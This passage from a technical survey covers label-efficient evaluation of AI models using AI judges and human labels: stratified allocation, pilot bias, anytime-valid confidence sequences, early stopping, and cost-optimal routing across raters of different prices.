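| Average of learned and score-based | 17 of 19 | 0.93 | 0.87–1.06 |

The learned allocation lost on every system. One possible reason comes from Post + rerank, where the judge was overconfident about the top stratum. The pilot took five labels per stratum, and the acceptance rate in the top stratum was 77%, so in about 27% of pilots all five of its labels were acceptances. In those runs the judge's errors there looked tiny, so the learned rule moved labels elsewhere.

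Averaging the learned and score-based allocations gave much better results. The average had a lower MSE on 17 of the 19 systems, with a median MSE ratio of 0.926. The two exceptions were the systems that rerank their results, where the score-based allocation did worst. Liu and colleagues weighted the two allocations equally for every system and fixed the weights before testing, so they did not tune the mixture to these results.

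The result did not carry over to the preference data. The mixture beat the score-based allocation in only one of eight cases, Chatbot Arena win rates with the Qwen judge, and only by 1.4%. Even on AttributedQA, the gain depended on Pooling. On every system, the mixture with the unbiased Composite estimator had an MSE 11–33% higher than the score-based allocation with Pooling. An evaluator who wants the improvement has to accept some bias, and the usual confidence intervals then miss the true value too often.

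The score-based comparison also suggests a simpler option, which is to spread a fifth of the labels proportionally and allocate the rest by judge scores. Because this option never uses the pilot's results, an evaluator could collect all the labels in one round, which also avoids the bias from pooling. This allocation beat fully proportional sampling on 17 of the 19 systems, whereas allocating the whole budget by judge scores did so on only 13. Its worst increase in MSE was 25%, compared with 72% when judge scores determined the whole allocation. On the preference data, its MSE ranged from 8% lower to 1% higher than with proportional sampling.

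A pilot seems hard to justify with budgets like these. Spreading part of the sample evenly provides much of the protection an evaluator might want from a pilot, without a second round of labeling.

### Starting an active method from nothing

Methods that choose individual items also need some information before they can start. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when to consult an expensive rater instead of relying on a cheap one. The rule needs the variance of the expensive ratings, the cheap rater's average squared error, its expected error on each item, and a cutoff above which every item goes to the expensive rater. The researchers tested two ways to get this information, a burn-in and a transfer from related data.

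They derived the expected error on each item from the AI judge's probabilities. They therefore needed labels only to estimate a few overall numbers and recalibrate those probabilities, which is easier than estimating a separate standard deviation for every stratum. However, the method still depends on the judge's confidence to identify difficult items.

In the burn-in version, the expensive rater labeled the first 200 items. The researchers used these labels to set the rule, then combined the labels' average with the later estimate, giving more weight to the more precise one. The baseline, which used only expensive ratings, received the same 200 labels. The burn-in version still beat the baseline on Chatbot Arena and AttributedQA, but by less than in the transfer test.

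Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the combined estimate as unbiased. However, the weights come partly from the same 200 labels that they multiply, which can introduce bias for the same reason as pooling. With 200 labels, the bias should be small.

The transfer test estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena, using rule settings taken from comparisons between other models. The method needed no burn-in and reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the baseline's budget.

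The expensive rater in the Arena test was a model, so the test doesn't show that the same saving is possible with human labels. Each label was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was a smaller model, Gemma-3 4B, that the researchers had trained to predict those verdicts. A judge may be much worse at predicting human preferences. On the full Arena comparison, choosing items by uncertainty was also only slightly better than sampling at a fixed rate, so most of the saving came from using the cheap rater rather than from selecting items.

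### Labels from earlier evaluations

Developers often test each new model on the same benchmark with the same judge. Labels from earlier rounds can then replace a pilot. An evaluator can use them to estimate how much human ratings vary in each stratum and how often the judge is wrong at each level of confidence. The evaluator can also use them to choose the number of strata, or try several designs on them to see which would have worked best.

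Using old labels instead of a new pilot adds no labeling cost and lets the evaluator fix the allocation before people label any of the new answers, which avoids the bias from pooling. People still have to label some of the new model's answers, because the old labels don't measure how good those answers are. If the old labels are misleading, the new estimate is less precise but remains unbiased, as long as every stratum gets a random sample.

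Liu and colleagues recommend matching the judge, the rating procedure, the quantity being estimated and the label budget as closely as possible. The budget matters because a design that helps with many labels may hardly help when there are few. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen as the judge, the 7.1% gain from allocating labels by judge scores shrank to 2.6% when people labeled only 5% of the pool. They also advise choosing a design on one set of labels and testing it on another.

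Reusing an allocation is riskiest when the evaluated model changes, even if everything else stays the same. For example, an evaluator who learned the allocation from the AttributedQA system RTR-2 would give as few labels as possible to the five lowest-scoring strata, because the human labels for RTR-2 never varied there. If people sometimes accepted low-scoring answers from the next system, the new estimate would be much noisier than expected.

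A new judge, a different grading prompt, revised instructions for raters or a different mix of questions can cause the same problem. Success with one model is therefore weak evidence of success with the next. Old labels are stronger evidence if they come from several models and show similar patterns across them.

A theorem by Yamin explains why more old labels alone cannot remove this risk. It concerns pilots that measure a short-term outcome when the researcher cares about a long-term one. Such a pilot, however large, cannot justify an unequal split unless the researcher assumes a limit on how much the standard deviations of the two outcomes differ. The same problem arises when researchers use labels for an old model to plan the labeling for a new one.

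Yamin solves this by choosing such a limit and widening each confidence interval by that amount. Suppose old labels show standard deviations of 0.02 in one stratum and 0.4 in another of the same size, with negligible sampling error, and the evaluator allows each to change by 0.1. The intervals become 0–0.12 and 0.3–0.5. Using their midpoints, 0.06 and 0.4, to divide the labels raises the first stratum's share from about 5% to 13%, which gives the evaluator a better chance of noticing if the judge is less reliable on the new model.

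## Are the confidence intervals still valid, and can labeling stop early?

An evaluator has only one sample, and must use it both to estimate the average and to judge how uncertain that estimate is. The usual 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat V},$$

where V̂ is the variance of the estimate, calculated from the same labels. About 95% of such intervals contain the true value if the estimate is unbiased and roughly normally distributed, V̂ is close to the true variance, and the evaluator fixed the number of labels in advance. A uniform sample of 500 labels usually meets these conditions. Selective labeling can make V̂ unreliable, because it leaves few labels in some strata or gives a few labels very large weights. An evaluator who stops as soon as the interval looks narrow enough has not fixed the number of labels in advance.

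### A variance estimate can be right on average and usually too small

Small samples can mislead a pilot, and they also distort the confidence interval. If people reject 5% of the answers in a stratum, a sample of five labels usually contains no rejections. The variance estimate is then zero, so the stratum adds nothing to the reported uncertainty. If the sample contains one rejection, the estimate is 0.2, more than four times the true variance of 0.0475. The estimate is right on average, but it is too low in most samples.

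Using a pilot to decide where the remaining labels go makes this worse, because a stratum whose pilot labels happen to agree gets few further labels that could reveal the mistake. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on the 19 AttributedQA systems, with 250 labels per system and nominal 95% intervals. Composite reuses pilot labels without bias, and Pooling averages all the labels in a stratum with equal weight.

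| Allocation after the pilot | Estimator | Coverage across the 19 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the pilot | Composite | 84.97–92.99% |
| Learned from the pilot | Pooling | 75.24–91.22% |
| Average of learned and score-based | Pooling | 88.09–93.54% |
| Average of learned and proportional | Pooling | 92.17–94.02% |
| Score-based, ignoring the pilot's results | Pooling | 93.75–95.08% |

In the first row, both the estimate and V̂ are unbiased. Across systems, V̂ averaged 0.993 to 1.009 times the true variance, but its median was only 0.55 to 0.75 times, so a typical interval was 13–26% too narrow. To confirm the cause, the researchers kept the same estimates and replaced V̂ with a fixed value calculated from the complete human labels. Coverage rose to 93.97–95.20%.

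Pooling also adds bias. With a learned allocation and the correct variance, coverage was still only 86.76–95.06%. Subtracting the bias as well raised it to 94.74–95.24%.

Intervals can fail even when no pilot is used. On the system Post + rerank, allocating 100 labels based only on judge scores gave intervals with 85.53% coverage. A likely reason is that the judge is overconfident about the top stratum, so the allocation puts too few labels there for a reliable variance estimate.

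The last row of the table is the simple design from the previous section, which spreads a fifth of the labels evenly and allocates the rest by judge scores. Its coverage is close to 95% because every count is fixed in advance and no stratum has only a few labels. Liu and colleagues advise checking coverage before relying on an interval, by drawing many samples of the planned size from an older pool that people have fully labeled. If coverage is too low, merging thinly sampled strata or giving them more labels may help.

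### Why repeated looks break an ordinary interval

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when the sample size is chosen in advance. If an evaluator recalculates the interval as labels arrive, the chance that at least one interval misses is higher. For normally distributed data and equally spaced calculations, it is about 14% with five calculations, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. An evaluator who stops as soon as the whole interval is above a passing grade is more likely to stop at an interval that misses the true value.

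Stopping at a target width is usually less harmful, because in large samples the width depends mostly on the number of labels. It can still fail badly with few labels. If people would reject 5% of answers, the first 20 labels contain no rejections 36% of the time. The ordinary interval for the acceptance rate is then 100% ± 0, so the evaluator stops with a wrong answer.

Cer-Eval keeps regrouping the questions as results come in and uses the same results to calculate its confidence interval, but its proof covers only groups fixed in advance. *CELEUS* (June 2026), a later paper on when to stop an evaluation, tested Cer-Eval in a simulation designed to expose this weakness. When Cer-Eval stopped, its intervals missed the true value in 16.1% of runs, although they were supposed to miss it in only 5%.

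### Building a confidence sequence

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore check the interval after every label and stop for any reason without making the interval invalid. The methods below build a confidence sequence in four steps.

**1. Turn each new label into an unbiased estimate.** Suppose the evaluator picks items from the pool one at a time, and q is the chance of picking the item that comes up. With Y for the new human label and f for the judge score of that item, calculate

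$$Z_t = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{already labeled}} Y_i + \sum_{\text{not yet labeled}} f_i\right] + \frac{Y - f}{Nq}.$$

The bracket uses human labels where they exist and judge scores elsewhere. The last term estimates the total judge error on the unlabeled items, as active statistical inference does. Whatever has happened so far, the average of Z over the possible next picks is the true pool average θ, so the evaluator may use every past label to choose the next item. This also makes the running total of Z − θ a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

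**2. Bet against a candidate value.** To test whether the true average could be m, start with one unit of imaginary money and multiply it at each step:

$$W_t(m) = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\big[1+\lambda_s\,(Z_s-m)\big].$$

The stake λ must be set before the next label arrives and be small enough that the money can never become negative. If m is the true value, each factor averages 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. A sensible strategy makes the money grow exponentially if m is wrong. The money is an e-process, which means a nonnegative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 when m is the true value.

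**3. Set a limit.** If m is the true value, the chance that W(m) ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. This bound holds no matter how many times W(m) is checked, so repeated looks are safe.

**4. Keep the surviving candidates.** At any point, the interval contains every value of m for which the money has never reached the limit. To rule out values that are too low as well as values that are too high, the evaluator places one bet that the truth is above m and another that it is below. *CELEUS* averages the money from the two bets and keeps the limit at 20, while *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) runs the bets separately with a limit of 40 for each.

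In the simplest case, the evaluator samples uniformly from a large pool and ignores the judge, so Z is just the label. In this example, people approve 90% of answers, and the candidate rate is 70%. With λ = 1, an approval multiplies the money by 1.3 and a rejection multiplies it by 0.3. These factors would average exactly 1 if the true rate were 70%. At the true rate of 90%, the money reaches 20 after about 26 labels in a typical run. Ruling out 80% takes about 86 labels with a smaller stake of λ = 0.5.

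The estimate reported when labeling stops may be biased if the stopping point depends on the data, even if it would be unbiased at any fixed number of labels. The guarantee therefore covers only the interval.

### Small labeling probabilities force small bets

Dividing a judge error by a tiny probability produces an enormous value of Z. Because the money must survive the worst possible label, the mere chance of such a value restricts every stake, even if the item never comes up. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July paper, give the limit for bets that the truth is above m:

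$$\lambda \le \frac{1}{m + 1/(Nh)},$$

where h is the smallest chance that any item has of being picked next. Under uniform sampling Nh is 1. If the judge's most trusted items have only a tenth of the uniform chance, Nh is 0.1.

The best stake is roughly the distance between the candidate and the true value, divided by the variance of Z. If the true value is 90%, the candidate is 87.5% and the variance is 0.1, the best stake is about 0.25. A floor at 40% of the uniform chance allows stakes up to 0.30, so it permits the best stake. A floor at 10% limits the stake to 0.09, and ruling out the candidate then takes about two thirds more labels, even if the variance is the same. Evaluators who use anytime-valid intervals thus have a second reason to keep labeling probabilities well above zero, in addition to avoiding the noise from rare, heavily weighted labels.

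### What the 2026 methods save

Four papers published between June and November 2026 combine confidence sequences with selective labeling. All four sequences are exact, meaning the coverage guarantee holds at every sample size without a normal approximation. The sequences differ in their assumptions and in what they were compared with.

*CELEUS* samples from a fixed pool and, by default, gives every remaining item at least 40% of the chance it would have under uniform sampling. Its interval for the pool is valid as long as scores are bounded and selection probabilities are known. To cover the wider population, it also assumes that the pool is a random sample and adds a margin that depends on pool size. At the paper's settings, this margin is 0.6 points on each side for a pool of 68,000 items and 4.7 points for a pool of 1,000. Labeling more items doesn't reduce the margin, so the smaller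 pool can't produce a population interval as narrow as 5 points wide.

The main experiments estimated the error rates of large open models on three benchmarks, using answer keys instead of human labels. Small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters helped predict the errors. The table shows the median number of labels needed for an interval 5 points wide.

| Benchmark | Standard betting sequence, uniform sampling | *CELEUS* without predictions, uniform sampling | Full *CELEUS* |
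|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method used 54–62% fewer labels than the standard sequence. Constructing the sequence differently, without predictions or selective labeling, used 37–46% fewer (middle column). Adding predictions and selective labeling reduced the remaining number of labels by a further 18–37%.

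On a fourth task, measuring the toxicity of model-written text, *CELEUS* needed 529 labels, while its uniform version needed 765. A toxicity classifier supplied the labels, and the paper includes no tests on human preference data.

Hsu and Shekhar also evaluate a model on a fixed set of questions, but they predict its answers from the records of earlier models. They assume the new model answers each question correctly with some fixed probability, independently of the others. Besides betting, they test a sequence based on likelihood ratios, which compares the predicted answers with the closest set of probabilities that would give the candidate average. Small selection probabilities harm this sequence less than the betting one, but bad predictions harm it more. No selection rule was best in all of their simulations.

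Their experiments, like those in *CELEUS*, test a finite grid of candidate values, so the computed intervals only approximate the exact ones. *CELEUS* also describes a more conservative calculation that preserves the guarantee.

In an October paper, Lin and colleagues audit the labels of an existing dataset. Their main case is 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, with experts checking the species. The method groups records by submitted species and camera station, and samples more from groups that are large and have an uncertain error rate. It mixes this rule with uniform sampling. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the errors arise.

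The method needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence, while an older confidence sequence needed 4,021. When both used the same confidence sequence, the method's selection rule also needed fewer checks than random sampling on all four datasets tested. The figures above come from one of these datasets, and the other three contain images and named entities.

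*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest test to an AI judge with human raters. Items arrive one by one from an unchanging source. Several language models score each item, and a random draw decides whether a person labels it too. After a burn-in of at least 30 labels with uniform sampling, the probability of human labeling follows the estimated standard deviation of the human label, with a fixed minimum.

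The method learns from past labels how to combine the models' scores, then bets on the combined result. It is based on empirical likelihood, which reweights the observations so that the scores of labeled items match those of all items. The paper also gives a confidence set based directly on empirical likelihood, but that set is valid only asymptotically and at a sample size fixed in advance. On Chatbot Arena, the betting sequence reached a width of 10 points after about 870 human labels, 21% fewer than the about 1,100 needed by the strongest competing method.

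### Is uniform sampling good enough?

Hsu and Shekhar found that uniform sampling was often hard to beat. When combined with betting, it did much better than a rule designed to make the bettor's money grow fastest, even when that rule was given the true probability of a correct answer to each question. They note a similar finding by Sfyraki and Wang (2026) in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*.

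Sfyraki and Wang reran the sequential survey experiment by Zrnic and Candès with different mixtures of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling. Fully uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the recommended equal mix. Uniform sampling was also about as good or better on politeness data, wine reviews and data with a simulated yes/no outcome.

In the original experiment, active sampling with a retrained model beat uniform sampling with a fixed model, so the gain could have come from the sampling, the retraining, or both. When Sfyraki and Wang retrained the model under both sampling rules, the advantage of active sampling disappeared. Retraining seems to have produced most of the gain on the survey.

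Their theory is less relevant to selective labeling. They derive a bound on the error that holds at every step, and show that a learning algorithm designed to minimize it ends up with a constant labeling probability, the highest the budget allows. But the theorem covers only rules that ignore the current item, so it does not apply to an evaluator who uses the judge's score for that item. The result is expected for the rules it does cover, because with them a higher labeling probability always reduces the variance.

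The experiments also don't measure the width of anytime-valid intervals, because Sfyraki and Wang calculated ordinary normal intervals at the end of each run. For the survey and the simulated data, they left out the square root that the uncertainty score should have for yes/no labels, and so lost part of the possible gain.

The main evidence that uniform sampling gives narrower anytime-valid intervals therefore comes from Hsu and Shekhar's simulations, where the limit on stakes explains much of the result. Methods with a substantial floor do benefit from selection. Lin and colleagues found a benefit on every dataset. In *CELEUS*, selection reduced the variance of Z by 27% on SST-2, 20% on MMLU and 5% on AG News, compared with uniform sampling using the same predictions.

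Better predictions of where the errors are would help more. When the *CELEUS* researchers gave the selection rule the true errors, it needed 20–67% fewer labels than uniform sampling. But on the toxicity task, they tried five floors from 10% to 80% of the uniform chance, and 80% worked best. Mostly uniform sampling with a moderate tilt toward doubtful items seems sensible for an evaluator who wants to stop early.

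### What early stopping costs, and when it pays

The papers mostly compare confidence sequences with each other. An evaluator could also fix the number of labels in advance, sample uniformly and ignore the judge. The next table adds this option. The fixed sample sizes in the first four rows are calculated for 95% confidence. The normal interval assumes the worst case, an average of 50%, and the exact interval uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that labels lie between 0 and 1. The last row uses the fixed-sample figures from Lin and colleagues, whose normal interval relies on the true variance.

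| Evaluation | Interval width | Labels with the confidence sequence | Fixed sample, normal interval | Fixed sample, exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CELEUS*, SST-2 | 5 points | 3,156 | 1,537 | 2,952 |
| *CELEUS*, MMLU | 5 points | 3,242 | 1,537 | 2,952 |
| *CELEUS*, AG News | 5 points | 5,840 | 1,537 | 2,952 |
| Gao and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 10 points | about 870 | 385 | 738 |
| Lin and colleagues, Kenyan wildlife | 4 points | 603 | 1,481 | 4,154 |

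In the first four rows, the simplest fixed design reaches the same interval width with fewer labels, even with an exact guarantee. The wildlife audit is the exception. Its errors cluster strongly by camera station, so selection saved more labels than the confidence sequence added.

Even under good conditions, a confidence sequence is considerably wider than an ordinary interval. For normally distributed data with a known variance, a standard confidence sequence extends about 3.03 standard errors to each side at the sample size it is tuned for, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. It is therefore 1.55 times as wide and needs about 2.4 times as many labels to reach the same width. Few of the designs in earlier sections save enough labels to offset that increase.

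Planning a few looks at the results requires fewer labels than allowing unlimited looks. An evaluator who will check exactly three times can use a 98.3% interval each time, and the chance that any of them misses the true value is at most 5%. These intervals are 22% wider than a single 95% interval, so matching its width takes about 1.5 times as many labels. Each interval still depends on a reliable variance estimate, so this approach does not fix intervals for strata with only a few labels.

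Stopping early can save labels when the evaluator doesn't know how variable they will be. A fixed sample planned for the worst case needs 1,537 labels for an interval 5 points wide. If people turn out to approve 95% of answers, a fixed sample of about 290 would have been enough, and labeling with a confidence sequence might stop at roughly 700. The evaluator could use labels from an earlier model to estimate the variability in advance, which would remove most of the advantage of stopping early.

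Stopping early is most useful for a decision with a threshold, such as whether at least 80% of answers are acceptable. An evaluator who wants an interval of ±3 points around that threshold has to plan for about 680 labels. In the earlier betting example, where the true rate was 90%, the sequence ruled out 80% after about 86 labels. At a true rate of 81% it would need nearly 10,000, so the evaluator also needs to set a limit on labels and should expect some evaluations to reach it without an answer.

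## Which rater should see which item when raters differ in price?

The designs so far treat judge scores as free and all human labels as equally expensive. But a large judge that reasons at length costs more to run than a small one, and a medical specialist charges more than a crowd worker. When prices differ, the evaluator has to decide how many items to evaluate and which of them to send to the more expensive rater.

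In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos and colleagues work out both decisions for a cheap weak rater, such as an AI judge, and an expensive strong rater, such as a person. The goal is to estimate the strong rater's average verdict. The evaluator keeps drawing new items until the money runs out, rather than working from a fixed pool. The weak rater scores every item, and the strong rater scores some of them.

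### The best fixed labeling rate

Suppose first that every item has the same probability p of going to the strong rater. Write H for the strong rating, MSE for the average squared difference between the two ratings, and c_g and c_h for the prices of a weak and a strong rating. With T items, the cost and the variance of the estimate are

$$\text{cost} = T\,(c_g + p\,c_h), \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{T}\left[\operatorname{Var}(H) - \text{MSE} + \frac{\text{MSE}}{p}\right].$$

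A lower p makes each item cheaper, so the budget covers more items, but each correction then carries more weight and more noise. Multiplying the two expressions removes T, and the product is smallest at

$$p^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{\text{MSE}}{\operatorname{Var}(H)-\text{MSE}}}.$$

If a judge costs 1% as much as a person, Var(H) is 0.25, and the MSE is 0.10, the best rate of human labeling is √(0.01 × 0.10/0.15), or about 8%. To match the precision of 500 human labels, the evaluator has the judge score about 2,750 items and people label about 225 of them. At a price of 1 per human label, this costs 225 + 27.5 ≈ 252, about half the 500 that human labels alone would cost.

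A free judge with the same errors would reduce the cost to 40%. The next table shows how quickly the savings shrink as the judge's price rises.

| Judge's price as a share of a human label | Best labeling rate | Cost compared with human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 43% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 10% | 26% | 77% |
| 20% | 37% | 96% |

The price of a weak rating should include everything the evaluator pays for an additional item, such as the cost of generating the answer. The rule assumes that new items never run out. A benchmark with 1,000 questions cannot supply 2,750, and Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the case of a limited supply to future work.

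### When the weak rater is worthless

The formula applies only while the MSE is below c_h/(c_h + c_g) times the variance of H. Above that limit, the best rate is 100%, and the weak rater contributes nothing. If the judge costs 1% of the human price, the limit is 99% of the variance.

This limit is too generous, because it comes from a comparison with an evaluator who labels every item and still pays for the judge. An evaluator can also skip the judge entirely. By the same algebra, the judge then saves money only if

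$$\frac{\text{MSE}}{\operatorname{Var}(H)} < \left(\frac{c_h-c_g}{c_h+c_g}\right)^2.$$

This makes little difference at 1% of the human price, where the limit falls from 99% to 96%. At 10% of the human price, the limit falls from 91% to 67%.

A judge that is weak in the sense of Dorner and colleagues' theorem always fails this test if it gives yes/no verdicts. If the evaluated model is right 90% of the time, the variance of the human labels is 0.09, but a judge that agrees with people on 90% of items has an MSE of 0.10. The evaluator can still get some value from the judge by regressing human labels on its verdicts and using the fitted values in place of the verdicts. This lowers the MSE to (1 − ρ²)Var(H), where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. At this accuracy, the best possible weak judge has a ρ² of 0.44. If its price is 1% of the human price, the mixed design costs about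 two thirds as much as human labels alone.

### Always asking a person about the hardest items

If the judge's errors are more common on some items than others, a single rate wastes money. Let u(x) be the expected squared difference between the two ratings on an item like x. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best rule has the form

$$\pi(x) = \begin{cases}\gamma\sqrt{u(x)} & \text{if } \sqrt{u(x)} \le t,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

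Below the cutoff t, this is the square-root rule again, but the prices now determine the multiplier. If no item exceeds the cutoff, γ is √(c_g/c_h) divided by √(Var(H) − MSE). In general it is

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{c_g/c_h + P(\sqrt{u}>t)}{\operatorname{Var}(H) - \mathbb{E}\big[u\,\mathbf 1\{\sqrt{u}\le t\}\big]}},$$

or 1/t if that is smaller. No formula gives the best t, but an evaluator can find it by trying a grid of values.

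In the earlier example, suppose the judge errs on 2% of one half of the items and 18% of the other, which leaves the MSE at 0.10. The rule sends about 4% of the easier half and 11% of the harder half to people, and the cost falls from 50% to 41% of the human-only cost. The judge's error does not exceed the cutoff on any item.

The cutoff matters when the judge is poor overall but reliable on some items. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and the judge errs on 1% of the items in one half and 25% in the other. The judge's overall error rate of 13% exceeds the variance of the model's correctness, 0.09, so the judge saves nothing if people label all items at the same rate. Under the item-dependent rule, people label everything in the half with 25% error and about a quarter of the other half, at 74% of the cost of using human labels alone.

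### Where the savings shrank

Angelopoulos and colleagues first tested the rules on simulated data in which they knew the error rates exactly. The savings fell as the weak rater became less accurate or more expensive, and rose as its errors became more unevenly spread across items. Yes/no ratings leave less room for improvement than unbounded ones, because an accurate judge's error rate is low and can't vary much between items.

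On real data, the gain depended on the task. In the Chatbot Arena test described earlier, the item-dependent rule was only slightly better than a fixed rate. To see what uneven difficulty could add, the researchers then kept only the quarter of comparisons on which the cheap rater was most certain and the quarter on which it was least certain. The item-dependent rule was clearly better than the fixed rate on this artificial subset.

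On unaltered data, the item-dependent rule had little advantage over the other rule. The two were close on AttributedQA, where people supplied the strong ratings. On ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, they performed about equally well, and both did much better than human labels alone. A version of the item-dependent rule that was given the judge's true errors did far better on ImageNet, so the uncertainty score was limiting the rule. On the Seahorse summaries, even that version gained little because the judge was too inaccurate.

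The fixed rate requires estimating only two quantities, Var(H) and the MSE, and it improved on human labels alone in every experiment. It is the better starting point unless the evaluator has evidence that the judge's confidence predicts its errors well. These experiments did not include the stratified human mean.

### Chaining several tiers of raters

An evaluation may have more than two kinds of rater, such as a cheap AI judge, crowd workers and experts. If the experts define the target, a crowd label is a proxy for it, like a judge score. If crowd workers are more lenient than experts, collecting more crowd labels doesn't remove the bias, and neither does a majority vote when most of the workers share it.

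The same correction that works for a judge works for the crowd, and corrections can be chained. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe such a chain. With f for the judge score, C for the crowd label and H for the expert label, its simplest form is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}(f)}_{\text{many items}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}(C-f)}_{\text{fewer items}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}(H-C)}_{\text{fewest items}}.$$

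Each average comes from its own random sample. In expectation, the f and C terms cancel, leaving the average expert rating. The method also tunes a weight for each rater, as PPI++ does for a single judge.

The chain saves money when adjacent raters agree well. Suppose an expert label costs 1, a crowd label 0.05 and a judge score 0.001. Experts disagree with the crowd on 4% of items and with the judge on 14%, and the crowd disagrees with the judge on 12%. If the disagreements between each pair of raters go equally often in both directions and every rating has a variance of 0.25, the following designs all match the precision of 500 expert labels.

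| Raters used | Expert labels | Crowd labels | Judge scores | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Experts and judge | 292 | 0 | 12,600 | 304 |
| Experts and crowd | 124 | 1,540 | 0 | 201 |
| All three | 117 | 1,030 | 10,400 | 179 |

Most of the saving comes from the crowd, because it agrees with the experts much more often than the judge does. Adding the judge to a design that already has a crowd saves another 11%.

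Cowen-Breen and colleagues allow the evaluator to buy any combination of ratings on an item, not only a chain. They calculate how many of each combination to buy and how to weight the ratings. The calculation needs the raters' prices and the covariances between their scores. The covariances come from items that every rater has scored. If they are known exactly, no other estimator has a lower worst-case MSE at the same budget.

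The researchers tested this on three tasks with 250 fully labeled items and varied each method's budget for additional judge scores. The method beat every single-judge and all-judges baseline at every budget. On Chatbot Arena, where people supplied the target labels, the best plan relied on the small judge Gemini 2.5 Flash at low budgets and used it together with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at high budgets. The larger judge alone was never the best choice, because its scores correlated no better with the human labels than the smaller judge's did. On a task about spotting errors in mathematical solutions, where the judges were the same model stopped at different points between 125 and 500 words of reasoning, the best plan at high budgets was a chain.

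*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) adds a choice of predictor for each item. Its method runs one of two predictors, or both, and then sets the item's probability of getting a trusted label. Across 47 combinations of dataset, prices and budget, its intervals were about 20% narrower than those from uniformly sampled labels at the same total cost. Restricting the method to the more expensive predictor narrowed them by 15%, and standard active statistical inference with that predictor narrowed them by 13%.

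Routing hardly mattered on the bank marketing data. The method sent at least 90% of cases to the cheap predictor alone, and at the prices examined, its intervals were only 1.7% narrower than those of the best single-predictor version. The results exclude the cost of the labels used to set up the method, so they suit an evaluator who will reuse the setup many times. None of the datasets contained human ratings of a model's answers. In the medical test, the trusted label recorded whether the researchers had altered a patient's laboratory results.

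Neither paper tests a chain of judge, crowd and experts. The estimator works for any raters, but how much such a chain saves in practice is still unknown.

### Escalating when the judge is unsure

A more familiar approach is to start with the cheapest rater and move to a more expensive one only when the cheaper one is unsure. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives this approach a statistical guarantee. A small judge compares two responses and reports its confidence. If the confidence is above a threshold, its verdict is used. Otherwise a stronger judge compares them, and if no judge is confident enough, the item gets no verdict.

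The thresholds come from a few hundred items that people have labeled. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and computes an upper confidence limit on how often the judge disagrees with people on items above it. It then loosens the threshold step by step and stops before the limit exceeds the tolerated disagreement rate. In the experiments, there is then a 90% probability that the judges agree with people on the items they judge at least as often as the user asked.

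On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of comparisons. With a target of 80%, a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged 77.6% of the comparisons and agreed with people on 80.2% of those, at about a fifth of the cost of running GPT-4 on every comparison. The guarantee also held when the researchers set the thresholds on one group of chatbots and tested them on another, so an evaluator may be able to reuse the thresholds.

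This guarantee covers individual verdicts. The average verdict can still be a poor estimate of the average human label, because the items without a verdict are not a random sample. The cascade tends to drop comparisons on which people are split. When Jung and colleagues collected several human labels per comparison, an average of 90.2% of raters sided with the majority on the judged comparisons and 81.5% on the others.

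With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade judged 63% of the comparisons. Suppose a model wins 70% of those and half of the rest. Its true win rate is about 63%, but the judged comparisons alone would give 70%, even if every verdict were right. Wrong verdicts can add up to 15 points of bias at 85% agreement. Jung and colleagues do not estimate averages, so their experiments don't show how large these biases are in practice.

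An evaluator who wants an average can keep the cascade but needs human labels in both groups. People label all or a random sample of the items without a verdict, and a smaller random sample of the items with one. Weighting the two groups by size then removes the bias. This is close to the item-dependent rule above, which also sends the least certain items to the strong rater and still checks some of the others.

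### A second label or a new item?

All of these rules take the human label as the target, although people often disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined three software engineering benchmarks used to test AI judges. In one, six people rated how well messages describe code changes, from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score to 8.5% of the messages on one criterion and 21% on the other. Their scores differed by at least two points on 45–50% of the messages.

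Whether to buy a second label for the same item depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Suppose the target is the average rating that a randomly chosen rater would give. Let σ_b² be the variance of the items' average ratings and σ_w² the variance among raters on the same item. With K ratings on each of n items, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right).$$

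With a fixed total of nK ratings, this is smallest at K = 1, because a rating on a new item reduces both parts, while a second rating on the same item reduces only the disagreement among raters.

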